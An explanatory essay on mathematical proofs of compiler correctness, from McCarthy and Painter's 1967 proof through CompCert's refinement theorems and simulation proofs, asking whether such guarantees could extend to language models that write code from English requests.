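# Compiler correctness proofs, and why they do not extend to turning English into code

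## Compilers, formal meaning and programs written from English

A compiler is a program that translates a source program, usually written in a language that people use, such as C or Rust, into a target program, usually made of instructions that a processor runs. Since the 1960s computer scientists have proved mathematically that certain compilers produce target programs that behave as the source programs prescribe. One of these compilers, CompCert, covers a large part of C and is practical enough for real software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also produce programs from requests in ordinary English, and many programmers call them the next kind of compiler. How far that comparison holds depends on what a compiler proof establishes and whether anyone could prove the same of a translator whose source language is English.

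### What a compiler does and how it goes wrong

A compiler translates, and most compilers also optimise, which means that they rearrange a program so that it runs faster or takes up less space. A small example of the translating half comes from McCarthy and Painter (1967), in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*. Their compiler handles only expressions made of numbers, variables and plus signs. Its target is a very simple machine with a row of memory registers and one special register, the accumulator, where all the arithmetic happens. For the expression x + 3 the compiler produces four instructions:

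```
load x     copy the value of x into the accumulator
sto t      save the accumulator in a spare register, t
li 3       put the number 3 into the accumulator
add t      add the contents of t to the accumulator
```

If x is 5, the accumulator holds first 5, then 3, then 8. The compiler translates every sum by producing code for the left side, an instruction to save the result, code for the right side, and an instruction to add. Either side may itself be a sum, so the rule works for expressions of any size. McCarthy and Painter's own example, (x + 3) + (x + (y + 2)), compiles to thirteen instructions.

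Compilers for full languages have many more rules than this, and their developers make mistakes in them. Sometimes a mistake crashes the compiler, which is a nuisance but at least visible. Miscompilation is worse. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, an introduction by the project's developers, uses the word for cases in which a compiler bug silently turns a correct source program into an incorrect executable. The problem then appears only when the program runs.

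In 2008 the computer scientist John Regehr found a case that fits in five lines. Apart from its names, the C function was this:

```
int compare(void) {
    signed char a = 1;
    unsigned char b = 255;
    return a > b;
}
```

The function tests whether 1 is greater than 255. It is not, so the function should return 0, which is how C represents "false". The version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux turned it into machine code that returned 1. GCC probably treated an unsigned byte as signed. The eight bits that stand for 255 in an unsigned byte stand for −1 in a signed byte, and 1 is greater than −1. *gcc-4.2.3 on Hardy/ia32 miscompiles simple code* (Regehr, 2008) reported that every other compiler gave the right answer, including the same release of GCC without Ubuntu's modifications. Ubuntu's maintainers shipped a fix that October.

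Testing has found many other compiler bugs. Regehr and three colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ for a program that has only one correct result, at least one compiler is at fault. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs after three years of testing, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. More recently, *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports on miscompilations in LLVM, the optimiser and code generator inside the standard Rust compiler and many others. LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 between July 2024 and September 2026, counting only those that could plausibly affect Rust programs.

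Compiler bugs don't matter much for most software, because programmers introduce far more bugs than compilers do. Leroy adds in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that tests catch some compiler bugs anyway, because people test the compiled program. But for aircraft controls and other critical systems, engineers may go to great lengths to prove that the source program has certain properties, and a single miscompilation can leave the compiled program without them. That is why people want to prove something about the compiler as well.

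### Formal semantics, formal specifications and proofs

Anyone who says the answer 1 is wrong needs some authority on what the function means. For C, that authority is an international standard written in English. A formal semantics can serve the same purpose by defining mathematically how every program in a language behaves. For McCarthy and Painter's expressions, it takes three clauses. The value of a constant is the number it stands for, the value of a variable is the number the program's current state assigns to it, and the value of a sum is the value of its left side plus the value of its right side. These clauses determine the value of every possible expression, because long expressions consist of shorter ones. McCarthy and Painter also wrote a semantics for the machine, with one clause for the effect of each of its four instructions. CompCert's developers had to write semantics for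 C and for the assembly languages of real processors, working from the relevant parts of the C standard and the manufacturers' manuals.

A formal specification is a different thing, although the two are easy to run together. It is a precise statement of how one particular program may acceptably behave, in a form that a machine can check the program against. CompCert's developers treat it as a set of acceptable behaviours, and a program satisfies the specification if everything it could possibly do falls within the set. Some specifications ask for very little, for instance that the program never divides by zero. Others pin down the result for every input. A specification for a sorting program might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers that were in the input. (With the second half missing, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.)

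A semantics determines what a program does, while a specification records what somebody wants it to do. A program can therefore have a definite meaning and still be the wrong program. Under the semantics of C, for example, Regehr's function returns 0 whether or not anyone had a reason to compare 1 with 255.

Testing and proof are two ways of finding out whether a program satisfies its specification. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs, which leaves its behavior on the rest unknown, and there are usually many more inputs than anyone can try. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need more than 580 years to get through them. A compiler can't be tested exhaustively even in principle, because its inputs are programs and there are infinitely many possible programs.

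A proof reasons logically from definitions and can cover infinitely many cases in a few pages. McCarthy and Painter proved that, for every expression in their language, if the machine's memory starts with the same values for the variables as the source program, the compiled code leaves the expression's value in the accumulator and changes no memory register below t, the first spare one. They used induction, which means they proved the theorem directly for the simplest expressions, then proved it for each larger expression by assuming it held for the parts. A constant compiles to a single instruction that puts the right number in the accumulator, and a variable to a single instruction that fetches its value. For a sum, they assumed that the code for each side works. The code for the left side leaves its value in the accumulator, and the next instruction saves that value in t. The code for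 the right side then runs, using spare registers only from t + 1 upwards, so the saved value survives, and the last instruction adds the two. These three cases cover every expression, because expressions in the language consist only of constants and variables joined by plus signs.

A careless compiler writer could overlook the remark about t + 1 and let both sides of a sum use t. The expression x + 3 would still compile correctly, because the code for 3 needs no spare register, and so would any sum with a single number or variable on the right. But in x + (y + 2), the code for the right side would overwrite the saved x with y. If x is 5 and y is 1, the machine would compute 4 instead of 8. A tester who tried only simple sums would never notice the error, but someone attempting the proof would get stuck at the step where the saved value has to be preserved.

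McCarthy and Painter's proof is short enough to check by hand. A similar proof for an optimising C compiler would fill hundreds of pages, and CompCert's developers reckoned that no mathematician would be willing to check it. They used Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant. People write proofs in a proof assistant, and the software checks every step mechanically. Lean is another example.

Hutton and Bahr's *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (2017) calls McCarthy and Painter's 1967 paper the first on compiler verification. The paper's ultimate goal was to use computers to check proofs that compilers are correct. That goal was remote at the time, when their language had one operation and their machine had no jump instructions, so it could not run a loop. Five years later, researchers redid a compiler proof of this kind in Stanford LCF, an early proof assistant. Over the following decades, others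 proved the correctness of small compilers for toy languages and of some sophisticated optimisations, but no one had verified a whole compiler for a language in industrial use. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, set out to do so in the mid-2000s with CompCert. It is a verified compiler, meaning that it has a machine-checked proof that it either reports an error or produces code that behaves as the source program prescribes. Leroy notes that many of the simple translations that textbooks treat as obvious turned out to be surprisingly hard to prove correct.

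### From an English request to a program

Unlike a compiler, a language model produces programs by predicting text. The model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers set the parameters by training the model on enormous collections of text and code, then train it further to follow instructions. To answer a request, the software around the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Code is also text, so the same procedure can produce a function that returns the larger of two numbers or a paragraph about that function. McCarthy and Painter wrote a rule for sums, but nobody wrote one for "the larger of two numbers", and whatever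 connects the English to the code is in the parameters.

In its simplest form, generating code with a language model runs in one direction, from the prompt through the model to the output. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) describes this one-way flow as the method's most significant limitation. The remedy is to turn the model into an agent, a system that can run commands and see the results. An agent writes code, passes it to an ordinary compiler, receives any error messages as further text and tries again. It can do the same with tests.

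Agents have become good at writing programs from English. In *The end of programming*, Dix (2026) describes building a feature that would open the database of InfluxData, the company he founded, to outside tools. He worked out the requirements and a rough architecture and gave them to Anthropic's model Fable, which had a working version fourteen hours later, with thousands of lines of code and tests. Dix then told the model to check everything against a running copy of the database, and it fixed a few bugs along the way. A second, larger feature took 28 hours. Dix would not call either feature ready for production. Developers differ in how closely they look at the code that agents write. In *Agentic Programming*, Fowler (2026) uses "agentic programming" for when people still care about the code and often review it in detail, and "vibe coding" for when they forget that the code exists.

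### The comparison with compilers

If people can forget that the code exists, the generated program starts to resemble machine code, which hardly any programmer reads. The software engineer Vivek Haldar drew this conclusion early, when the coding assistant Copilot could solve only about half of a set of beginners' exercises at the first attempt. In *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs*, Haldar describes compilers in the most general sense as translators from one language to another, and a program that turns English into working code fits that description. In *LLMs are compilers*, he expected that models would eventually become as reliable as ordinary compilers, and that programmers would then inspect generated code as rarely as they now inspect assembly.

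Supporters also point to history. In the 1950s many programmers distrusted compilers because, as Haldar explains in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, they expected compiled code to be slower than handwritten code and feared losing control over the machine. Then Fortran, the first widely used high-level language, cut a program of 1,000 assembly instructions to about 50 statements. By 1958, according to one survey, its compiler was generating more than half of the code running on IBM's computers. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) recalls older colleagues who at first checked the assembly code their compilers produced but eventually stopped. Dash thinks the pattern may be repeating, with teams that write specifications and enforce tests but never read the generated code.

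By early 2026, people commonly compared AI coding tools to compilers. Fabisevich (2026), in *Read The Code (Sometimes)*, quotes a post by the developer Steven Troughton-Smith: "These agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming". Grady Booch, a veteran of software engineering at IBM, called AI coding tools "akin to what was happening with compilers" in an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*. According to AI Engineer's *The New Code* (2025), Sean Grove of OpenAI gave a talk that year in which he compared developers who keep the generated code and throw away the prompt to people who discard their source code and carefully preserve the compiled binary.

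The fullest case comes from a pseudonymous essayist, deadneurons, in *English is the new programming language*. The essay describes C as a specification language with a deterministic compiler, and says English is becoming "a specification language with a probabilistic compiler". Deadneurons also answers the usual objections. Programmers fix a misbehaving C program by editing the C rather than the assembly, and they can likewise fix a generated program by telling the model in English what happened and what should have happened. Programmers once complained that compiled code was ugly, but that turned out not to matter. The same prompt may produce different code on different days, but only the behaviour has to stay the same, so any code that passes the tests and meets the specification will do. Deadneurons also argues that translation into code was only ever the slow and expensive part of programming,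 while the hard part was, and still is, knowing what one wants and saying it precisely. The essay bases its argument on Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Fable has since far surpassed.

Ball (2026), in *What I believe about the future of software development*, expects that before long most bugs will be "you asked for the wrong thing" bugs rather than coding bugs. Even if this is right, and models get as good at writing code as compilers are at producing assembly, deadneurons's phrase "meet the specification" still needs explaining, because the specification is in English. McCarthy and Painter could state their compiler correctness theorem because they had a semantics for both the source language and the machine, and could require the two to agree. The question is what people would have to prove about a translator from English, and whether anyone can state it.

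## What it means for a compiler to be correct

McCarthy and Painter's 1967 theorem compares the value of an expression with the number its compiled code leaves in the accumulator. That is enough for sums, but a C program may read files, print, run for months or crash, and no single number can describe all of this. Later researchers kept the form of the theorem but replaced the number with a description of everything that can be observed from outside the program during a run. The form is easiest to follow on a machine slightly more convenient than McCarthy and Painter's.

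### A compiler for a stack machine

A stack machine keeps its intermediate results in a pile and works only on the top of it. One instruction pushes a number onto the stack and another loads a variable's value onto it. Each arithmetic instruction takes the top two numbers off and puts the result back. Blazy (2023), in *Verified compilation*, introduces the whole subject with a compiler for such a machine, which students now prove correct as an exercise. It has one rule for each kind of expression:

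```
compile(n)      =  push n
compile(x)      =  load x
compile(a + b)  =  compile(a), compile(b), add
compile(a * b)  =  compile(a), compile(b), mul
```

Here n is any number, x any variable, and a and b any expressions. The outermost operation in (2 + 3) * 4 is the multiplication, so the compiler produces the code for 2 + 3, then the code for 4, then mul:

```
instruction    stack afterwards, top first
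push 2         2
push 3         3  2
add            5
push 4         4  5
mul            20
```

The compiled code has no brackets, so the order of the instructions determines the order of the operations. The expression 2 + 3 * 4 means 2 + (3 * 4), which compiles to push 2, push 3, push 4, mul, add, and leaves 14 on the stack.

The correctness theorem is one line:

```
run(s, [], compile(e)) = [eval(s, e)]
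```

The state s assigns a value to every variable, and eval(s, e) is the value of the expression e in that state, according to the semantics of the source language. On the left, run(s, k, p) is the machine's final stack after it runs the code p starting from the stack k, and [] is the empty stack. So if the machine starts with an empty stack and runs the compiled code, it finishes with only the expression's value on the stack.

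Anyone who tries to prove this directly by induction gets stuck almost at once. In (2 + 3) * 4, the code for 4 starts with a 5 already on the stack, and the theorem covers only runs that start with an empty one. The way out is to prove something stronger:

```
run(s, k, compile(e)) = eval(s, e) :: k
```

Now k is any stack at all, and :: puts a number on top of it. The code for e adds e's value to the stack and leaves everything underneath alone. (McCarthy and Painter needed their clause about the registers below t for the same reason.)

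The proof also uses the fact that running two pieces of code in a row gives the same result as running the second on the stack the first leaves behind. The cases for numbers and variables are immediate, as before. For a * b, assume that the claim holds for a and for b. Starting from k, the code for a produces eval(s, a) :: k. The claim for b holds for every starting stack, so the code for b then produces eval(s, b) :: eval(s, a) :: k. Finally, mul replaces the top two numbers with their product, which is the value of a * b by definition, and leaves k underneath. Sums work the same way. Setting k to the empty stack gives the original theorem.

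### Observable behaviour

Expressions always have a value, but a program with a loop may never finish. Blazy adds loops to the toy language and first proves that whenever a source program terminates, its compiled code also terminates, with the same values in the variables. This falls short of correctness because the theorem doesn't cover source programs that run forever. A compiler could satisfy it and still turn an endless loop into a program that stops immediately. The gap matters for programs such as flight control software, which is supposed to run until somebody switches it off.

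Leroy therefore compares observable behaviours. A behaviour consists of a run's outcome and its trace, which is the sequence of inputs and outputs. A run can terminate, continue forever, or go wrong. It goes wrong when it reaches an operation to which the language gives no meaning, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. In C, this is called undefined behaviour. According to CompCert's manual, which follows the C standard, the trace also includes every access to a "volatile" variable, a memory location that a hardware device might read or change.

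A program's behaviour does not include internal details such as the contents of registers or the order of calculations. A program that prints 20 and stops has the same behaviour whether it calculates (2 + 3) * 4 as it runs or the compiler worked out the answer beforehand. Optimisation depends on this, because an optimiser has to be free to change how a program computes its results.

### Semantic preservation

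Write S for a source program, T for the target program that the compiler makes from it, and B for a behaviour. S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ⇒ means "implies" and ⇔ means "if and only if". The most obvious definition of correctness is that S and T have exactly the same behaviours:

```
∀B   (S ⇓ B  ⇔  T ⇓ B)
```

Leroy considers this definition too strong to be usable. Suppose that the function f prints the letter a, that g prints b, and that a C program computes f() + g(). The C standard allows either call to happen first, so the source program has two possible behaviours, printing ab or printing ba. A compiler has to pick one order, so the target program has only one behaviour. By the definition above, the compiler is incorrect, even though the language allows either order. The order can also change the value of the sum. In Blazy's version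 of the example, f adds 1 to a shared variable that starts at zero, g subtracts 1 from it, and each returns the new value. The sum is then 1 if f runs first and −1 if g does.

Equality is also too strict a requirement when the source program contains an error. Blazy gives a program that sets x to 1/0, never uses x, and returns 0. Under the semantics, this program goes wrong. A compiler that detects that x is unused will delete the division, and the target program then terminates normally. A definition that ruled this out would force compilers to keep every unused division whose divisor might be zero.

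The usual definition makes room for both:

```
S safe  ⇒  ∀B (T ⇓ B  ⇒  S ⇓ B)
```

"S safe" means that no possible behaviour of S goes wrong. If S is safe, the target program T may have fewer behaviours than the source program S, but no new ones. This is called refinement. For example, if S can print ab or ba, a program that prints only ab refines S, but one that prints aa does not. The program with the unused division isn't safe, so the condition doesn't constrain its compiled code.

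Many languages and many intermediate forms inside compilers are deterministic, meaning that a program has exactly one behaviour once its inputs are fixed. For these, Leroy uses a form that runs in the other direction, from source to target:

```
∀B ∉ Wrong   (S ⇓ B  ⇒  T ⇓ B)
```

Wrong is the set of behaviours that go wrong, and ∉ means "not in". The source-to-target form requires every behaviour of S that doesn't go wrong to be a behaviour of T too. The f() + g() example fails this requirement, because S can print ba and T can't. If both programs are deterministic, though, the source-to-target form is equivalent to refinement. To see that it implies refinement, suppose that it holds, S is safe, and T has behaviour B. S has exactly one behaviour, B′, which doesn't go wrong, so T has B′ too. Since T has only one behaviour, B and B′ are the same, so S has behaviour B, as refinement requires.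 The converse follows by a similar argument.

Leroy prefers this form because it is easier to prove. A proof can follow the source program one step at a time and show that the target program matches each step. Starting from the target program is harder because one source step often becomes several instructions, and partway through them the target program may not match any state of the source program.

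None of this yet mentions what the program is for. What its users care about is whether the compiled program meets its formal specification. Leroy writes S ⊨ Spec if S is safe and all its behaviours satisfy the specification Spec. The property that users want is then:

```
S ⊨ Spec  ⇒  T ⊨ Spec
```

If S ⊨ Spec, then S is safe, so by refinement every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S. All behaviours of S avoid going wrong and satisfy Spec, so all behaviours of T do too. This argument holds for any Spec, so one proof of refinement covers every specification.

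The converse also holds. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) describes this as well known for the simplest form of refinement. For a safe program S, let Spec be the condition "is one of the behaviours of S". S trivially satisfies Spec. If compilation preserves every specification, the compiled program T also satisfies Spec, so T does only what S could do. Preserving a program's meaning is therefore equivalent to preserving every specification it satisfies. This is why a compiler's developers can do their job without knowing what any particular program should do.

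Leroy lists a weaker property, that if the source program S is safe, then the compiled program T is safe. This property has a long history because it covers guarantees such as never accessing memory that doesn't belong to the program. By itself it wouldn't make a compiler useful, since a compiler that translated every source program into one that stops immediately would satisfy it.

*The Next 700 Compiler Correctness Theorems* (Patterson and Ahmed, 2019) traces this way of defining correctness to a 1973 paper by F. Lockwood Morris, whose theorem it describes as essentially the same as the one CompCert's developers proved more than thirty years later. Patterson and Ahmed attribute the approach's longevity to how little a reader has to understand, since the statement takes about a dozen symbols once the two semantics are defined.

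### Programs with undefined behaviour

Refinement begins with "S safe", and a great deal hangs on those two words. Here is another of Blazy's C programs, slightly shortened:

```
int main() {
    int x[2] = { 12, 34 };
    printf("%d\n", x[2]);
    return 0;
}
```

The array has two elements, x[0] and x[1], so x[2] lies outside it. Compiled C code doesn't normally check array bounds, so this program will usually print whatever number is in the next piece of memory and end normally, though it might crash. Either result is consistent with the compiler being correct, and so is any other, because S isn't safe and refinement therefore guarantees nothing about T.

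In the division by zero example, undefined behaviour was harmless because the compiler replaced an error with something better. That can't be relied on in general, and Abate and colleagues point out that undefined behaviour often leads to exploitable security holes. They also explain how it affects reasoning about the compiled program. Machine code can do things that a source language may have no way to express, such as writing directly to the hard drive. To show that a compiled program never does so, one has to show that its source program has no undefined behaviour, not just that it contains no instruction to write to the drive.

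Refinement as stated above also guarantees less than it could. If a program prints "ready" and later reads outside an array, it is unsafe, and refinement doesn't guarantee even the "ready". If a program goes wrong on one input in a million, refinement guarantees nothing for the other inputs either. CompCert has had a stronger theorem since 2010. According to CompCert's *Module Complements*, a file of consequences of the main proof, every behaviour of the target program either equals some behaviour of the source program or "improves" on one that goes wrong. An improved behaviour has the same trace up to the point where the source program goes wrong, after which the target program may do anything. This theorem guarantees the "ready" and also covers the runs on the other inputs.

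The same file contains a specification that compilation does not preserve, "the program goes wrong on an undefined behavior". A source program that goes wrong satisfies it, but the compiled version may not. CompCert's theorem about specifications therefore covers only those that rule out going wrong, a condition Leroy had built into the meaning of S ⊨ Spec. The restriction is mild because few people need to prove that their program will go wrong.

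### Verified compilers and successive passes

So far the definitions concern one source program and one target program. A compiler has to get every pair right, and it may also refuse to compile a program, because of a syntax error, for example, or because the program is too large for it. Leroy writes Comp(S) = OK(T) when the compiler turns S into T, and Comp(S) = Error when it refuses. With S ≈ T standing for whichever preservation property one has chosen, a compiler is verified if it comes with a formal proof that:

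```
∀S, T   (Comp(S) = OK(T)  ⇒  S ≈ T)
```

A compiler that reports an error for every program meets this definition, because it never produces a target program that could be wrong. Leroy accepts this and treats whether a compiler handles the programs people care about as a matter of quality to check by ordinary testing. This is sensible, because users notice straight away when a compiler rejects their program but may never notice a miscompilation.

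The definition also doesn't specify how the compiler produces T. Developers can prove the compiler itself correct, or they can check S ≈ T separately for each pair of programs, a method called translation validation.

Real compilers work in passes. One pass might simplify the source program, another translate it into an intermediate language and a third choose the machine instructions. Proofs about the separate passes can be combined into a proof about the whole compiler. Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, a second turns I into T, and refinement has been proved for each. If S is safe, every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S. None of those behaviours goes wrong, so I is also safe and the second proof applies. Every behaviour of T is therefore a behaviour of I, and so of S. If either pass reports an error, so does the whole compiler, and there is nothing to prove.

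Adding a pass to the toy compiler shows how much work this saves. The new pass, fold, calculates sums and products of constants in advance, so that (2 + 3) * 4 becomes 20 and compiles to the single instruction push 20. Its correctness proof only has to show that eval(s, fold(e)) = eval(s, e), so it doesn't involve the stack or the machine. The existing theorem needs no new proof, because it already holds for every expression, including fold(e). Running compile(fold(e)) therefore leaves eval(s, fold(e)) on the stack, which equals eval(s, e). CompCert's developers divided their proof into fifteen such pieces, but they had to write a formal semantics for each of the eight intermediate languages between C and assembly.

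### Running time, memory and secrets

The theorem covers only observable behaviour, which, according to CompCert's manual, excludes execution time and memory consumption. A compiler that inserted a billion useless instructions before every addition would therefore still preserve semantics, even if the program had to operate a brake on time.

Memory creates a further difficulty, since a real machine can run out of it and the source language may have no notion of that happening. The target program can then do something that the source program never does. Abate and colleagues propose a general definition that covers such mismatches. It uses a relation, written ~, to specify which source traces match which target traces, instead of requiring the traces to be equal. A compiler is correct with respect to ~ if, for every trace t that the target program can produce, the source program can produce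 some trace s with s ~ t. If ~ is equality, this is plain refinement without the safety condition. CompCert's rule for undefined behaviour is another instance. For CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, a target trace matches a source trace if the two are equal or if the target trace breaks off early with a message that memory has run out.

Loosening the relation weakens the guarantee. For any choice of ~, Abate and colleagues show how to calculate what a source specification guarantees about the target program, and what someone would have to prove about the source program to guarantee that the target program meets a target specification. In the memory case, the specification "never runs out of memory" becomes a requirement that no source program meets, so reasoning about the source code cannot establish it. A compiler whose programs all ran out of memory at the first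 instruction would satisfy the relation, much as a compiler that always reports an error counts as verified.

Leaks of secret information are a more serious omission, because programmers work hard to prevent them and a correct compiler can undo the work. An attacker who can measure how long a program takes to decrypt messages may be able to work out the key if the program does different things for different keys. Cryptographers therefore write "constant-time" code, in which no branch and no memory address depends on a secret. Blazy (2024), in *Verified compilation*, gives a pair of C functions that illustrate the idea. Apart from their names, they are:

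```
unsigned branching(unsigned x, unsigned y, bool secret)
{ if (secret) return y; else return x; }

unsigned masked(unsigned x, unsigned y, bool secret)
{ return x ^ ((y ^ x) & (-(unsigned)secret)); }
```

Both return y if the secret is 1 and x if it is 0. The first branches on the secret. The second computes y ^ x, which marks the bits where x and y differ, and ANDs it with a mask that is all ones if the secret is 1 and all zeros otherwise. It then flips the bits of x that are still marked, which gives y if the secret is 1 and leaves x unchanged if it is 0. The second makes the processor execute the same operations whichever value the secret has.

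Since the two functions always return the same result, replacing the second with the first changes no observable behaviour, so refinement permits it. Ordinary compilers make such replacements. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six kinds of processor. They ran the compiled code with different secret keys, keeping everything else fixed, and looked for differences in the branches taken and the memory addresses used. Across 44,604 combinations, they found leaks introduced by the compiler on every kind of processor and at every level of optimisation. The compilers had recognised patterns of arithmetic and replaced them with branches or memory lookups. Some of the leaks were in code that its developers had formally proved free of such leaks at the source level, so those proofs evidently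 did not carry over to the compiled code. Some of the leaks may be impossible to exploit, and the method cannot show that code is free of leaks.

Barthe (2026) writes in *Formalization of Security* that the classic notion of refinement does not preserve security properties. Abate and colleagues are more exact about secrecy. Checking whether a program leaks a secret requires comparing two runs with different secrets and the same public inputs. The program is secure if an observer can't tell them apart. Refinement preserves this property when the observer sees only the trace and the source and target traces are of the same kind. It no longer guarantees secrecy when the observer of the target program can see more than the trace contains. For example, if one secret leads to a run of 42 time units and another to a run of 43, with identical outputs, the source-level guarantee still holds, but the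 secret leaks through the running time.

Blazy and colleagues remedied this with a second theorem. They built a version of CompCert, CT-CompCert, and proved both the usual result and a new one, that if the source program is constant-time then so is the target program. The new theorem needs a semantics that records leakage, in this case the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) gives a neat way to state such a theorem for deterministic languages. For each program, there must be a fixed function that calculates the target's leakage from the source's. The function doesn't depend on the secret, so two secrets that produce the same leakage in the source also produce the same leakage in the target.

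### Linking with other code

All the definitions so far assume that the compiler receives a complete program. Patterson and Ahmed object that it hardly ever does. Almost every C program uses the standard library, which someone compiled separately, perhaps with a different compiler or partly from assembly code. A tool called a linker joins the pieces. For a long time, CompCert's theorem did not apply when users linked its output with other code.

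A theorem about part of a program is harder to state than one about a whole program, because a part has no behaviour until something completes it. Suppose a programmer compiles a piece of C code, S, and links the result with machine code M. The linked program should behave like the uncompiled S combined with M, but no language contains both C and machine code. The theorem therefore needs a stand-in for M that can be combined with S. Patterson and Ahmed show that the many competing definitions of correctness differ mainly in where this stand-in comes from.

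If M came out of the same compiler, the stand-in is M's own source code. CompCert adopted this solution in version 2.7, and adding it revealed a bug that appeared only when people compiled files separately. Another compiler, Pilsner, allows any M that is provably equivalent to some source code, whichever compiler produced it. Compositional CompCert, a separate project, defines how modules in different languages interact, so M needs no source-language equivalent as long as it follows CompCert's rules for using memory. Each step admits more code and makes the theorem harder to understand. It can also make passes harder to combine, since under some of these definitions a new pass may force the developers to redo the proofs of the old ones.

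How to handle linking in compiler correctness proofs is still partly open. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) uses a semantics that defines a module's meaning as the calls it receives and makes, each with its arguments and the contents of memory, and the replies. Linking two modules turns calls between them into internal steps. *Linking as Evaluation* (2026) observes that verified compilers still treat linking as outside the source language, and that CakeML, which can compile new code while a program runs, doesn't support compiling and linking part of a program.

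### Definitions that every compiler satisfies

A definition of correctness is worthless if every compiler satisfies it. Abate and colleagues give two examples. In the first, every source trace matches every target trace. In the second, a source trace s matches a target trace t whenever some program can produce s and its compiled version can produce t. The flaw in the second is less obvious: any trace the compiled program can produce counts as a match by definition.

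Patterson and Ahmed construct a similar case for linking. Their deliberately bad definition combines source code with machine code by first compiling the source code with the compiler under examination, so the theorem compares the compiler's output with itself. Both definitions are faulty because their standard of correctness depends on the compiler, whereas Leroy defines S ⇓ B independently of any compiler.

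A user who relies on a correctness theorem has to understand its statement, though not its proof. Patterson and Ahmed argue that if the statement becomes as complicated as the compiler, the user might as well read the compiler instead.

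## How CompCert proves semantic preservation

In 2009 Leroy published two accounts of CompCert, which then compiled C only for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. Leroy describes its compilation methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s. The novelty was that every source, intermediate and target language had a formal semantics, and every pass had a machine-checked proof. The longer account, *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009), gives enough detail to follow one of the proofs from beginning to end.

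### From C to PowerPC assembly

The source language, Clight, is a large subset of C. In 2009 it had pointers, arrays, structures and recursive functions, but it lacked features such as 64-bit integers, goto and functions with a variable number of arguments. Expressions in Clight can't have side effects, so an unproved part of the compiler first had to turn a sum such as f() + g() into two calls in a fixed order, followed by an addition.

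The semantics of Clight specifies some behavior that the C standard leaves open, such as the sizes of data types and the result of adding two signed integers whose sum doesn't fit. Other undefined operations make a Clight program go wrong. To define exactly when an array access is out of bounds, the semantics treats memory as separate blocks, and a pointer as a block plus a distance in bytes from its start. An array x of two four-byte integers occupies an eight-byte block, so x[2], at distance 8, is past the end.

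Eight intermediate languages lie between Clight and PPC, CompCert's version of PowerPC assembly:

| Language | What is new compared with the language before |
|---|---|
| C#minor | No types; separate operators for integers, floating-point numbers and pointers |
| Cminor | Simple local variables no longer live in memory |
| CminorSel | Operators that the processor offers, such as "add a constant" |
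| RTL | A graph of single instructions, with an unlimited supply of variables |
| LTL | Processor registers and stack slots in place of variables |
| LTLin | A list of instructions with labels and jumps in place of the graph |
| Linear | Explicit moves between registers and the stack, and around function calls |
| Mach | A fixed layout for each function's part of the stack |

Nine of the 14 passes translate from one language to the next. The other five optimise code within one language, for example by replacing a calculation on known constants with its result. Many of the languages differ only slightly from their neighbours. A conventional compiler would use fewer, but Leroy found it more convenient for the proofs to treat each variation as a separate language.

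The developers wrote the proved parts of the compiler in Coq, which includes a small programming language as well as a logic. Each pass is a function in that language, so a proof can be directly about that function, much as the proof for the stack machine was about compile. Coq then translates these functions into Caml, a conventional programming language, and an ordinary Caml compiler makes the executable. Many textbook compiler algorithms modify data in place, which Coq's language doesn't allow, so the developers had to rewrite them.

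### The simulation diagram

The stack machine proof used induction on the structure of expressions. That is not enough for a program with loops, since a run may execute the same instruction any number of times, or forever. CompCert's proofs instead reason about the program's execution step by step.

The semantics of RTL, for example, describes single steps from one state to the next. A state contains everything that affects how the program continues: the current point in the code, the values of the variables, the contents of memory, and the functions waiting for a call to return. A run is a chain of such steps. A step may add an event (an input or output) to the trace, but most do not.

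To prove a pass correct, one first chooses a relation between source states and target states. S ~ T means, roughly, that the target program has reached the corresponding place with the corresponding data. One then proves three things. The two programs start in related states. If the source program has finished with some result, any related target state has finished with the same result. And every step of the source program has a match in the target program:

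```
S1 ------ ~ ------ T1
 |                  |
 | e                | e
 v                  v
S2 ------ ~ ------ T2
```

The simulation diagram starts from two related states, S1 ~ T1, and a source step from S1 to S2 with event e (or with no event). The proof must show that the target program can reach, from T1 and with the same event, a state T2 such that S2 ~ T2.

The theorem about whole runs follows from applying the diagram repeatedly. The starting states are related, so the target program can match the source program's first step. The resulting states are also related, so it can match the second step, and so on. If the source program finishes, the target program also finishes, with the same events and result. If the source program never finishes, there is always another step to match, so the target program runs forever with the same trace. If the source program goes wrong, it reaches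 a state from which the semantics allows no further step, so the target program has no step to match there.

This gives the source-to-target form of preservation. To get refinement from it, Leroy only needs the target language to be deterministic, which is easy to prove for single-threaded machine code.

Many passes change the number of steps. One source step may become several target steps, which is fine as long as together they produce the same event. A source step that becomes no target step needs more care. Branch tunnelling, a pass that removes jumps to other jumps, has many of these. Suppose points 4 and 5 of a program do nothing except continue to the next point, while point 6 does some work. The pass redirects every jump to point 4 to point 6. As the source program moves from 4 to 5 to 6, the target program stays at 6.

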